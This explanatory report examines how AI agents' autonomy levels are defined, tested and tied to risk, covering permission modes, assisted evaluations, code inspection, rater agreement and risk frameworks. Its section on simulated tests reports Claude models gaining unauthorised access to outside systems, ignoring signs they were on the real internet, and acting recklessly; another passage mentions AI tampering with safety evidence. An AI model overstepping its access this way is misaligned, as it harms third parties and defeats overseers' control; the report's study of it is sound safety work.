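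The default has since changed. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default that required approval for every file edit and command, much like step approval in the bug-fixing example. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, where the automatic check replaces most prompts. An update in October announced the same default for most of the company's other Claude apps. The AI Agent Index's entry still lists permission as required for edits and commands, which was accurate at its cutoff date but no longer describes how a new session starts.

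Someone rating the product by its default would therefore have had to change its level in August, even for customers whose model and tools stayed the same. Customers who had already chosen and pinned a default would have seen no change.

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, as of December 2026, lists six modes that users can switch between during a session. One mode never asks the user and refuses any action that would have needed a prompt. Anthropic recommends it for automated scripts. An agent in this mode has high autonomy because it needs no one's involvement, but its agency may be very low because it can do only what somebody has approved in advance. Another mode bypasses nearly all prompts, although the agent still asks before certain dangerous deletions unless the user turns that prompt off too.

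The user's role can change without the user switching modes. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A session might then begin with the agent working alone and end with the user approving each command. Calling the whole session L4 would be defensible, but it would miss the return to manual approval, which is the change that mattered most to the user.

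Wu and colleagues recommend going further and varying permission by action. Low-risk actions would go ahead without approval, risky ones would need it, and some would never be allowed. This is sensible because an engineer's attention is better spent on a command that deletes a database than on one that lists files. A well-designed product would then have several levels at once, so a fixed level for the whole product would become less accurate as its permissions improved.

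In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2026 managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. They can collaborate closely with one agent while the others work unobserved, so one person may have several roles in the same product at the same time.

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the Codex paper, for example. Outsiders are beginning to get access, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR and other researchers examined similar usage data and could draw their own conclusions. METR's study was still under way at the time. Until such studies are common, the exact percentages deserve some caution, but anyone with the product can easily confirm that it has very different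 modes.

### What a range or a default tells a buyer

A vendor might accept that its product has no single level and still publish a range, which can be useful, particularly when it is narrow. A buyer can tell from Comet's range of L4 to L5 that employees will have little chance to intervene once a task has started. A company that needs employees to correct work halfway through can rule Comet out without a trial. A buyer could similarly infer from ordinary ChatGPT's range of L1 to L2 that it is probably a poor choice for work that has to continue overnight.

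A wide range still gives some information, though less than a narrow one. A bank can learn from a range of L1 to L4 that Claude Code can work under close supervision and that someone can loosen that supervision. The bank should then ask who can loosen it. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode entirely. The range that matters to the bank is the one left after its administrators restrict the settings, which may be much narrower than the published one.

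The default is also useful because many people never change it. When Claude Code required approval by default, most sessions had at least some manual approval, even among experienced users. A buyer who assumed that employees would keep the default would have been right more often than not. The buyer could use that assumption to plan a training course, but not to promise a regulator that an engineer approves every command.

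A description of a product's default setting should also give the date and version number. A buyer who chose Claude Code in July 2026 because it asked before each command could have found a month later that it started in auto mode for new employees, unless an administrator had fixed the setting. For products such as ChatGPT Agent, where the request could change the level, the buyer would also need to know which kinds of request led the agent to act.

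The bug-fixing agent could be called "a coding agent with an L5 mode", following the driving standard's phrase "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle". That name describes what the product can be set to do without specifying what any particular company has set it to do. The company can then assign a separate level to its own setting.

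## How a claimed level can be checked

If the software company says that its bug-fixing agent runs at L4, the evidence a customer needs to check the claim depends on what the company has rated. The company keeps much of that evidence internal.

| What the level describes | Evidence that would support it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Recordings of people using the agent, or a test with a user on hand | Whoever runs the product or the test |
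| Program | The code | The developer, or anyone if the code is public |
| System | Results on test tasks | Anyone with access to the system |
| Configuration | The full specification, and tests of that exact version | Whoever chose the settings |
| Deployment | Permissions, logs of real work and reviewers' decisions | The organisation using the agent |
| Type of task | Judgements by workers and AI experts | Anyone who can survey them |
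| Finished piece of work | A record of who did what | The people who did the work |

Capability is among the easiest of these to test from outside. That may be one reason why, as Lassiter and Bent report, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

### Assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sketches a different test, called an assisted evaluation. On an ordinary benchmark, the agent works alone and the tester counts its successes. In an assisted evaluation, the agent can turn to a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent and who logs the help they give. The tester looks for the least involvement with which the agent reaches a chosen success rate, *T*:

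1. The agent attempts the tasks with no user. If its success rate is at least *T*, it is at L5.
2. If not, it tries again with a user who approves or refuses its actions, as an L4 user would.
3. If it is still below *T*, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at L3. Later rounds add the closer collaboration of L2 and then the direction of L1.
4. Once the agent reaches *T*, the tester reads the log and assigns the level that best matches the help it needed.

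If *S*(*ℓ*) is the agent's success rate with the involvement typical of level *ℓ*, the result is roughly:

Level = max { *ℓ* : *S*(*ℓ*) ≥ *T* }

An L1 rating takes five rounds. To save money, the tester can start at the level they expect, then reduce the user's involvement if the agent succeeds or increase it if the agent fails.

Suppose that *T* is 80% and a research agent gets these invented results:

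| Round | What the user may do | Success with the old model | Success with a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 62% | 85% |
| 2 | Approve or refuse | 71% | Not needed |
| 3 | Also give advice and preferences | 84% | Not needed |
| Result | | L3 | L5 |

With the old model, the agent needs consultation to reach 80%, so the tester rates it L3. The developer then switches to the better model and changes nothing else. The agent now reaches 80% without help, so the tester rates the same design L5.

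The result also depends on choices unrelated to the agent. The agent with the old model would be at L4 if *T* were 70% and at L5 if it were 60%. Scoring can also change the level. Angelidis and colleagues report that on one benchmark of satellite-image agents, a more lenient AI judge raised scores by up to about 15 percentage points. A rise of nine points would move the agent in the example from L3 to L4.

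The test also needs many tasks. If the 84% came from 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 90%, so the tester couldn't be confident that the true rate was above 80%. Reaching that confidence would take nearly 400 tasks, or almost 1,200 runs over the three rounds, two-thirds of them with a user standing by. OSWorld, a benchmark mentioned in the framework's paper, has 369 tasks.

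Using an AI agent as the standby user would make this cheaper, but the choice of user can affect the level. A simulated approver that checked every request carefully would catch mistakes that real users miss. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, for example, missed the dangerous command. Real users also differ. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent, model and data-science task. Experts more often broke the task into parts and reviewed the agent's output critically, while novices more often delegated and reviewed the output superficially.

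That study also shows why the tester should define success carefully. The more a participant delegated, the more of the task they tended to finish, but the more likely their solution was to be invalid. Of the 15 who presented a trained model, 11 had constructed the outcome from the variables they then used to predict it, which makes a useless model look accurate. A tester who counted finished work could easily give the agent a higher level than one who checked whether the work was correct.

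### Does the test measure the design?

The jump from L3 to L5 is hard to reconcile with the framework's central claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The level rose by two because the model got better, even though the developer didn't redesign the user's role. The first round is close to Wang and colleagues' measure, which openly treats autonomy as a matter of capability.

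The tension arises only if the agent can continue without the user's answer, which means that the developer has left the decision to consult largely to the model. An agent whose scaffold made it wait for the user's advice could not score 85% alone, however good its model, because it would stop at the first question. So the test detects a role that the code enforces, but it mostly measures capability where the code leaves the choice to the model.

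Feng, McDonald and Zhang could reply that the model is part of the agent's specification. They already say that changing the specification can invalidate an autonomy certificate, so a new level after the switch is consistent with their procedure. But they would then have to accept that a developer can change the level without making any decision about the user's role.

They could also say that the test is meant to help developers choose a level, since one question they want it to answer is which level a developer should build an autonomy case around. On this view, the L5 result means that the agent is good enough to work alone, but the developer can still add approval steps and apply for an L4 certificate. This is a sensible use of the test and resembles ExxonMobil's procedure, in which capability sets the maximum level of autonomy and the company then decides how much to allow.

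But "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also wants certifiers to be able to verify a developer's claim, and here the test can make a dangerous error by understating an agent's autonomy. Suppose the company sets up the agent with the old model to work all night without asking anyone. It succeeds only 62% of the time alone, so if it does better with advice, the test puts it at L3. In practice its user is an observer, which is L5. A certificate based on the test would be two levels too low because the agent performs poorly on its own.

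The paper first says that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests, but the test it then describes measures the involvement the agent needs. These can differ: an agent may ask for advice it could do without, and the overnight agent needs more involvement than it requests. To measure requests instead, a certifier could run the agent at its normal settings, record what it asks for and see what it does when nobody answers. The success rate would be a separate result, so a better model would change the level only if it changed how the agent involved its user.

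*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, proposes a rate that could accompany the level. The rate is the number of points at which a person must intervene, divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. If a workflow has 40 such decisions and a person must approve 10 of them, the rate is 25%. This measures the design directly but leaves out questions the agent chooses to ask.

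Testers can also score recorded runs, but they may confuse the same two things. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a model read each run and score the agent's autonomy. The score drops if someone has to correct the agent, but not if the agent asks necessary questions. An agent that works badly therefore scores as less autonomous, even if it never tried to involve anyone.

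### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose inspecting the code of an agent's scaffold without running it. This is cheaper than a live test, and the agent can't do any damage because it isn't running. They score five attributes, each at one of three degrees of autonomy. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. The last column shows how many applications got each score.

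| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Lower / middle / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible but finite | No set end | 2 / 5 / 3 |
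| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

Most of the scores come from settings in the code. For example, an AutoGen agent with `human_input_mode` set to `NEVER` gets the highest autonomy score for that attribute. Switching to a better model doesn't change the setting, so code inspection avoids the main problem with assisted evaluation.

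"Autonomy" is broader here than in the five-role framework, since actions and environment are closer to what Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat as agency. This makes it useful to keep the attributes separate. For example, the application GPT-Academic can run any code on the host computer with no set end, but it always consults its user. A single level would hide either how much the application can do or how involved the user is.

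Cihon and colleagues conclude that developers mostly keep a framework's default settings, so whoever writes the defaults has a lot of influence over how much oversight agents get. Their environment scores support this less clearly. AutoGen runs code in a protective container by default, yet seven of the ten applications got the highest environment score, which under the paper's scoring rules means the container was off.

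Code shows when a program will ask for input, but not how the user responds or whether they understand the question. In AutoGen, even an agent set to `ALWAYS` ask may continue after a delay if it has an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues say that knowing the intended users' needs and competence would help but is beyond their method.

Teams of agents are even harder to check, because one agent may talk to a person while the others work without any input. Two of the ten applications were built this way, but one got the highest score for human involvement and the other got the lowest. The difference may be justified, since the person can be the main source of input or only a fallback, but a reader would not guess from the scores that the two designs were alike.

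Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check but also want to observe how the user and agent interact. The two methods complement each other because a certifier could read the code to find out which approvals the agent cannot skip, and use live tests to check whether the agent consults the user when the code leaves that choice to the model.

### Who can see what

Neither method is much use to someone without access to the agent, and access varies a great deal:

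| Who is checking | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Documentation, demonstrations, public code and their own trial of the product | Other customers' settings and habits |
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the model's responses | The rest of the customer's system |
| Agent's developer | The code, the defaults and its own tests | Some customers' settings, and checks made outside the product |
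| Deploying organisation | Its own settings, permissions, staff and logs | How the underlying model works |

Outsiders can sometimes inspect code as well as documentation. Seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index had open-source frameworks, but Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and chose not to analyse code, which kept the method the same for all 30.

How much a company can see of an agent's work depends more on the company's role than on its technical skill. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but sees only separate requests from the agents that other companies build on its models. It could therefore check a claim about the user's role far better in its own product than in a customer's product.

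Responsibility for an agent can also be split so that nobody sees the whole agent. A business that builds an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform chooses the triggers and approvals, but can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use their agents. An assessor would need evidence from both to check such an agent's level.

The deploying organisation can best observe the agent's real work, including the approval logs, but only if the product keeps records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many enterprise agents, they couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

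An organisation can also create evidence before it relies on an agent. Angelidis and colleagues, for example, want crisis-response agents to go through replays and unreleased live runs. In a later stage, the emergency service would put the agent's maps through its normal quality control and record how many it rejects. An outsider could run the replays from public archives, but the other stages need the service's cooperation.

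### Do raters agree?

Even with good evidence, two assessors might assign different levels. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether independent raters give the same agents the same levels on the five-role scale or any other scale for whole agents. The AI Agent Index used second annotators, but they reviewed existing entries instead of rating the products independently. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, and the paper doesn't report how many involved autonomy levels.

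Cihon and colleagues provide some evidence from a related task, in which three researchers scored the ten AutoGen applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks.

The low figure for actions may exaggerate the disagreement. When nearly everything gets the same score, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, so a few differences lower the agreement score sharply. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of agents from their code repositories. Its three judges gave the same mark in 75 of 76 ratings of whether an agent's instructions were explicit and had an owner, but their agreement score was 0.00. They agreed almost perfectly (0.99) on whether an agent could ask for clarification, which suggests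 that raters can identify specific features of the user's role more reliably than an overall level.

Ma and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a five-level scale. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the 20 sessions, read the prompts and transcripts, and independently rated how much each participant had delegated. They chose the same level in only half of the sessions, though they were never more than one level apart. That may be good enough for research on general patterns, but it would be a problem for a certificate, because one level separates a user who gives advice from one who only approves. These raters also had far more evidence about each session than most assessors would.

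Asking people about their own use isn't a good substitute. In the same study, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed.

Explicit rules might help. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,535 survey responses from Microsoft developers by the highest level of autonomy each would accept. A response was L3, for instance, if the AI needed approval before acting, and L4 if it acted by default but the developer could veto it. Short written answers are much easier to classify than working agents, but an assessor could write similar rules for approval settings and stopping points. With a bad rule, such as counting every session with automatic approval as L5, raters would agree perfectly and still misclassify sessions in which the user watches the agent closely and interrupts it.

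## What a level says about risk

A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous agent, even when every assessor agrees on the level. In the money-earning test from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the L5 agent passes and the L4 agent fails, but the risks are about the same if the L4 agent needed only one click of approval.

How close the risks are depends on how often the L4 agent stops for approval. Suppose each approval takes ten seconds. In an eight-hour shift, one person could keep 2,880 L4 agents earning money if each needs one approval a day, but only six L4 agents if each needs one a minute.

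The risk also depends on who gives the approval. Someone running a scam will approve whatever brings in money, so for deliberate misuse the L4 agent is nearly as dangerous as the L5 one. An honest shopkeeper whose agent proposes selling customers' addresses can refuse, so the approval is a safeguard, provided the shopkeeper reads the request.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the example to criticise AI companies' safety frameworks, which are policies that tie precautions to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 framework and Google DeepMind's framework from early 2025 set some thresholds by whether a model could complete a task autonomously. The three authors want testers to also examine how much help an agent needed.

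Both companies have since revised their frameworks. The table compares some thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April.

| Company and threshold | What would meet it | Must the AI work alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No |
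| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge | To some extent |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation | Only for the first condition |
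| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | No |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost | Yes |

The weapons threshold is the clearest case of danger without autonomy. An L1 agent could meet it by answering an attacker's questions, even if the attacker made every decision and did all the physical work.

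Anthropic's second condition for automated research largely avoids the problem in the revenue example. It requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9²). The company could meet the condition even if researchers approved every step their agents took. Similarly, Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated into workflows, not from a model alone.

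The thresholds for full replacement still depend on what AI can do unaided, and there is good reason to keep them. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the risk "absent mitigation measures" because it assesses what a model could do without safeguards before it assesses the risk that remains with them. An approval step is a safeguard, and someone who stole the model could remove it. Google DeepMind's testers also try to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. A tester who did this well would remove the L4 agent's approval step or supply the approval. The criticism therefore applies mainly to tests that treat one product's failure as a limit of the model.

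A model can reach a threshold without being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet its automated-research threshold. The next day, five days after METR's review, it stated in a filing to investors that it had met that threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. Both statements can be true because the first is about a model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

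Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings depends even more on where the AI works. The company expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they might influence how their successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The same model would not have these opportunities if it were drafting letters for a shop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore assesses internal and external use separately, and reversible threats separately from irreversible ones.

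### One scale for autonomy and another for agency

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a May 2026 paper from the German research institute fortiss, gives an agent in a regulated setting two levels. Its autonomy scale uses the five user roles to describe how the person and the agent divide control, review and responsibility. Its agency scale describes what the agent can reach and change:

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
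|---|---|---|
| L1 | Work only with material someone supplies | Summarise a document |
| L2 | Use safe local tools, without access to external systems | Find missing fields in a draft form |
| L3 | Read external sources but not change them | Search a case-law database |
| L4 | Make external changes that are cheap to undo | Add a pending note for a caseworker to check |
| L5 | Make external changes that are costly to undo | Submit a filing that takes a formal appeal to reverse |

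If both money-earning agents can make payments, both are at agency L5. Their autonomy levels differ by one, but their agency rating shows the danger they share.

The paper counts reversibility towards agency because it treats it as a property of the action. Designers can sometimes change how reversible an action is. With "write staging", the agent creates a draft record that becomes official only in a later step. This lowers the action from agency L5 to L4, whatever the user's role. "Tool fencing" limits what a tool accepts, for instance by rejecting any attempt to fill in a field reserved for a person.

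An agent can be high on one scale and low on the other. One of the paper's examples has high agency because it updates official records, but low autonomy because a person must trigger each step. Another continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without anyone approving them. It has high autonomy but low agency, since it can't alter an official record. The paper describes both agents as workable under strict rules. It identifies the greatest obstacles for an agent that is high on both scales, such as one that files contracts without anyone signing off each step.

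They reason that people have fewer chances to correct a highly autonomous agent, so it should have only the powers it can use reliably by itself. A better model can handle more, so the same levels of autonomy and power may be acceptable with one model and too risky with another. They sketch this trade-off as curves but have no formula for it and haven't measured it.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. A public body's agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Once the classifier was accurate enough, the designers removed a mandatory human check and kept it only for items the classifier was unsure about. Most items therefore go out at autonomy L5. The paper classes the emails as reversible, at agency L4, partly because a recipient can notice a misdirected document. That is reasonable if the only harm is delay, but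 if the document is a medical letter, the wrong person has already read private information, and noticing the mistake doesn't undo that.

Agents that only read can still leak information, for example by putting a confidential name into a web search. The agency scale ranks changes to records better than it ranks leaks like this.

### Combining the user's role with other risks

The TrustX framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, scores data risks separately. It takes an agent's level on the five-role scale and twelve other scores, each from 1 to 3, and assigns one of three risk tiers:

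| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | Decisions affect one task | Decisions affect the whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Actions are independent | Actions feed into continuous loops |
| Action authority | It only reads or advises | It can execute full transactions |
| System reach | It uses one internal system | It reaches third-party systems or several domains |
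| Blast radius | Harm would affect one user or a small group | Harm would affect the whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Its actions are fully reversible | Its actions are irreversible or cascade |
| Control authority | It works alone | It directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Its data is public or harmless | Its data is regulated or highly valuable |
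| Aggregation risk | It doesn't combine data | It combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
| Data egress | Outputs are tightly limited | Data can leave through several tools or external routes |

A score of 2 covers the cases in between. An agent is in Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or its user-role level is L5. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every score is 1. A user-role level of L3 or L4 can also move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2, although the paper doesn't define "borderline".

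The average never affects the result. If every score is 1, the average must be 1. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1. Apart from the borderline cases, the rule is simply:

Tier = the highest of the twelve scores, or 3 if the agent is at L5

The user-role level rarely changes the tier either, because an L5 agent would normally score 3 for autonomy. A single 3 puts an agent in Tier 3, because Liu and colleagues want one serious risk to count however many low scores surround it. The drawback is that an agent with one score of 3 gets the same tier as an agent with twelve. An L5 agent in a sealed simulation is also in Tier 3, although according to the framework that defined L5, this is one of the few settings where such an agent may be justified.

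The recommended controls depend on the tier. Tier 1 calls for documentation and logs, Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 may require outside validation and board approval. A checklist, which includes whether the agent handles personal information, also affects the choice of controls but doesn't change the tier.

Liu and colleagues scored a typical agent of each of their seven types:

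| Type of agent | User-role level | Average score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | L1 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Decision support | L1–L2 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | L3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical agent | L5 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Autonomous agent | L5 | 2.33 | 3 |

The decision-support system only advises people, yet its tier is higher than the transaction agent's because it may use regulated data, such as patients' records. The transaction agent's score is doubtful, which weakens this example as evidence that the level and the risk can diverge. The agent got 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise, although the paper describes it as executing purchases and payments. A score of 3, which the rubric gives for full authority to execute transactions, would put it in Tier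 3 as well.

The knowledge assistant is a more convincing example. It is in Tier 2 when it uses ordinary internal documents to answer questions. If an organisation gives it regulated data and a memory that lasts between sessions, it moves to Tier 3, even though the user's role stays the same. The scores are illustrative and the agents are imagined, so they show how the rule works but not how often each type of agent causes harm. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that two assessors may interpret the scores differently.

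### Simulated tests with a real connection

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

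The intended test and the actual one would get the same rating on most scales:

| What the level describes | Would the internet connection change the rating? |
|---|---|
| User's role | No, because nobody intervened while the agent worked in either case |
| Program | No, because the code was the same |
| System | No, because the model had the same abilities |
| Configuration | The level might stay the same, but a certificate for an isolated environment wouldn't cover a connected one |
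| Deployment | Yes, if the assessor knew about the connection |
| Type of task or finished work | No, because the assignment and the AI's share of the work were the same |

The connection could raise an agent on the fortiss paper's agency scale from L2, where it uses only local tools, to as high as L5. The agent's TrustX tier wouldn't change, because an agent working without any user involvement is already in Tier 3. But its scores for system reach and blast radius would rise, so an organisation using the framework should keep the twelve scores as well as the tier.

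Even a deployment rating would have been wrong if the assessor had relied on the test's description. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. To rate the environment correctly, the assessor would have had to check from inside it whether the internet was reachable. The same check is necessary before using a sandbox to justify running an agent at L5.

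An accurate description of the environment isn't enough to prevent harm, though. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which its testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Risk depends on the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings. Anthropic found that its models had ignored evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it recreated one incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation. But the three models would have the same user-role level and access in that test, so neither rating would show the difference.

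### When one level is all anyone knows

A single level can still help someone decide which agents to examine first. A simple estimate of an agent's expected harm is:

Expected harm = consequential actions × error rate × share of errors nobody stops × average damage per error

The user-role level mostly affects the third factor. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 consequential actions and get 1% of them wrong, making ten errors. One agent's user is an approver who catches half the errors, so five get through. The other's user is an observer (L5), so all ten do. All else equal, the L5 agent is twice as risky, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that risk rises with autonomy. An assessor who has 500 unfamiliar agents to review and knows only their levels should therefore start with those at L5.

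The other factors are rarely equal. An error might cost $20 for one agent and $20,000 for another, a difference that would far outweigh the effect of the approver. Organisations also tend to allow more autonomy where mistakes matter less, as ExxonMobil did with its two systems. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, sending meeting reminders scored more than twice as high for autonomy as retrieving medical records. In a well-run organisation, a high level may therefore mean that someone judged the possible damage to be small, so a high level is a stronger warning when nobody remembers choosing it.

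A low capability rating can be more reassuring than a low autonomy level, at least for the most severe risks. Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of the thresholds acceptable to deploy, because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. A company could still lose its customer records, because even a weak model can delete a database if it has permission.

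The user-role level can also help testers decide what to examine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest testing long-term planning more rigorously in L4 and L5 agents, whose users have little say in the plan. For L2 and L3 agents, they suggest examining how the agent decides when to ask for feedback. An L3 agent that plans well can still be dangerous if it doesn't recognise when it needs advice.
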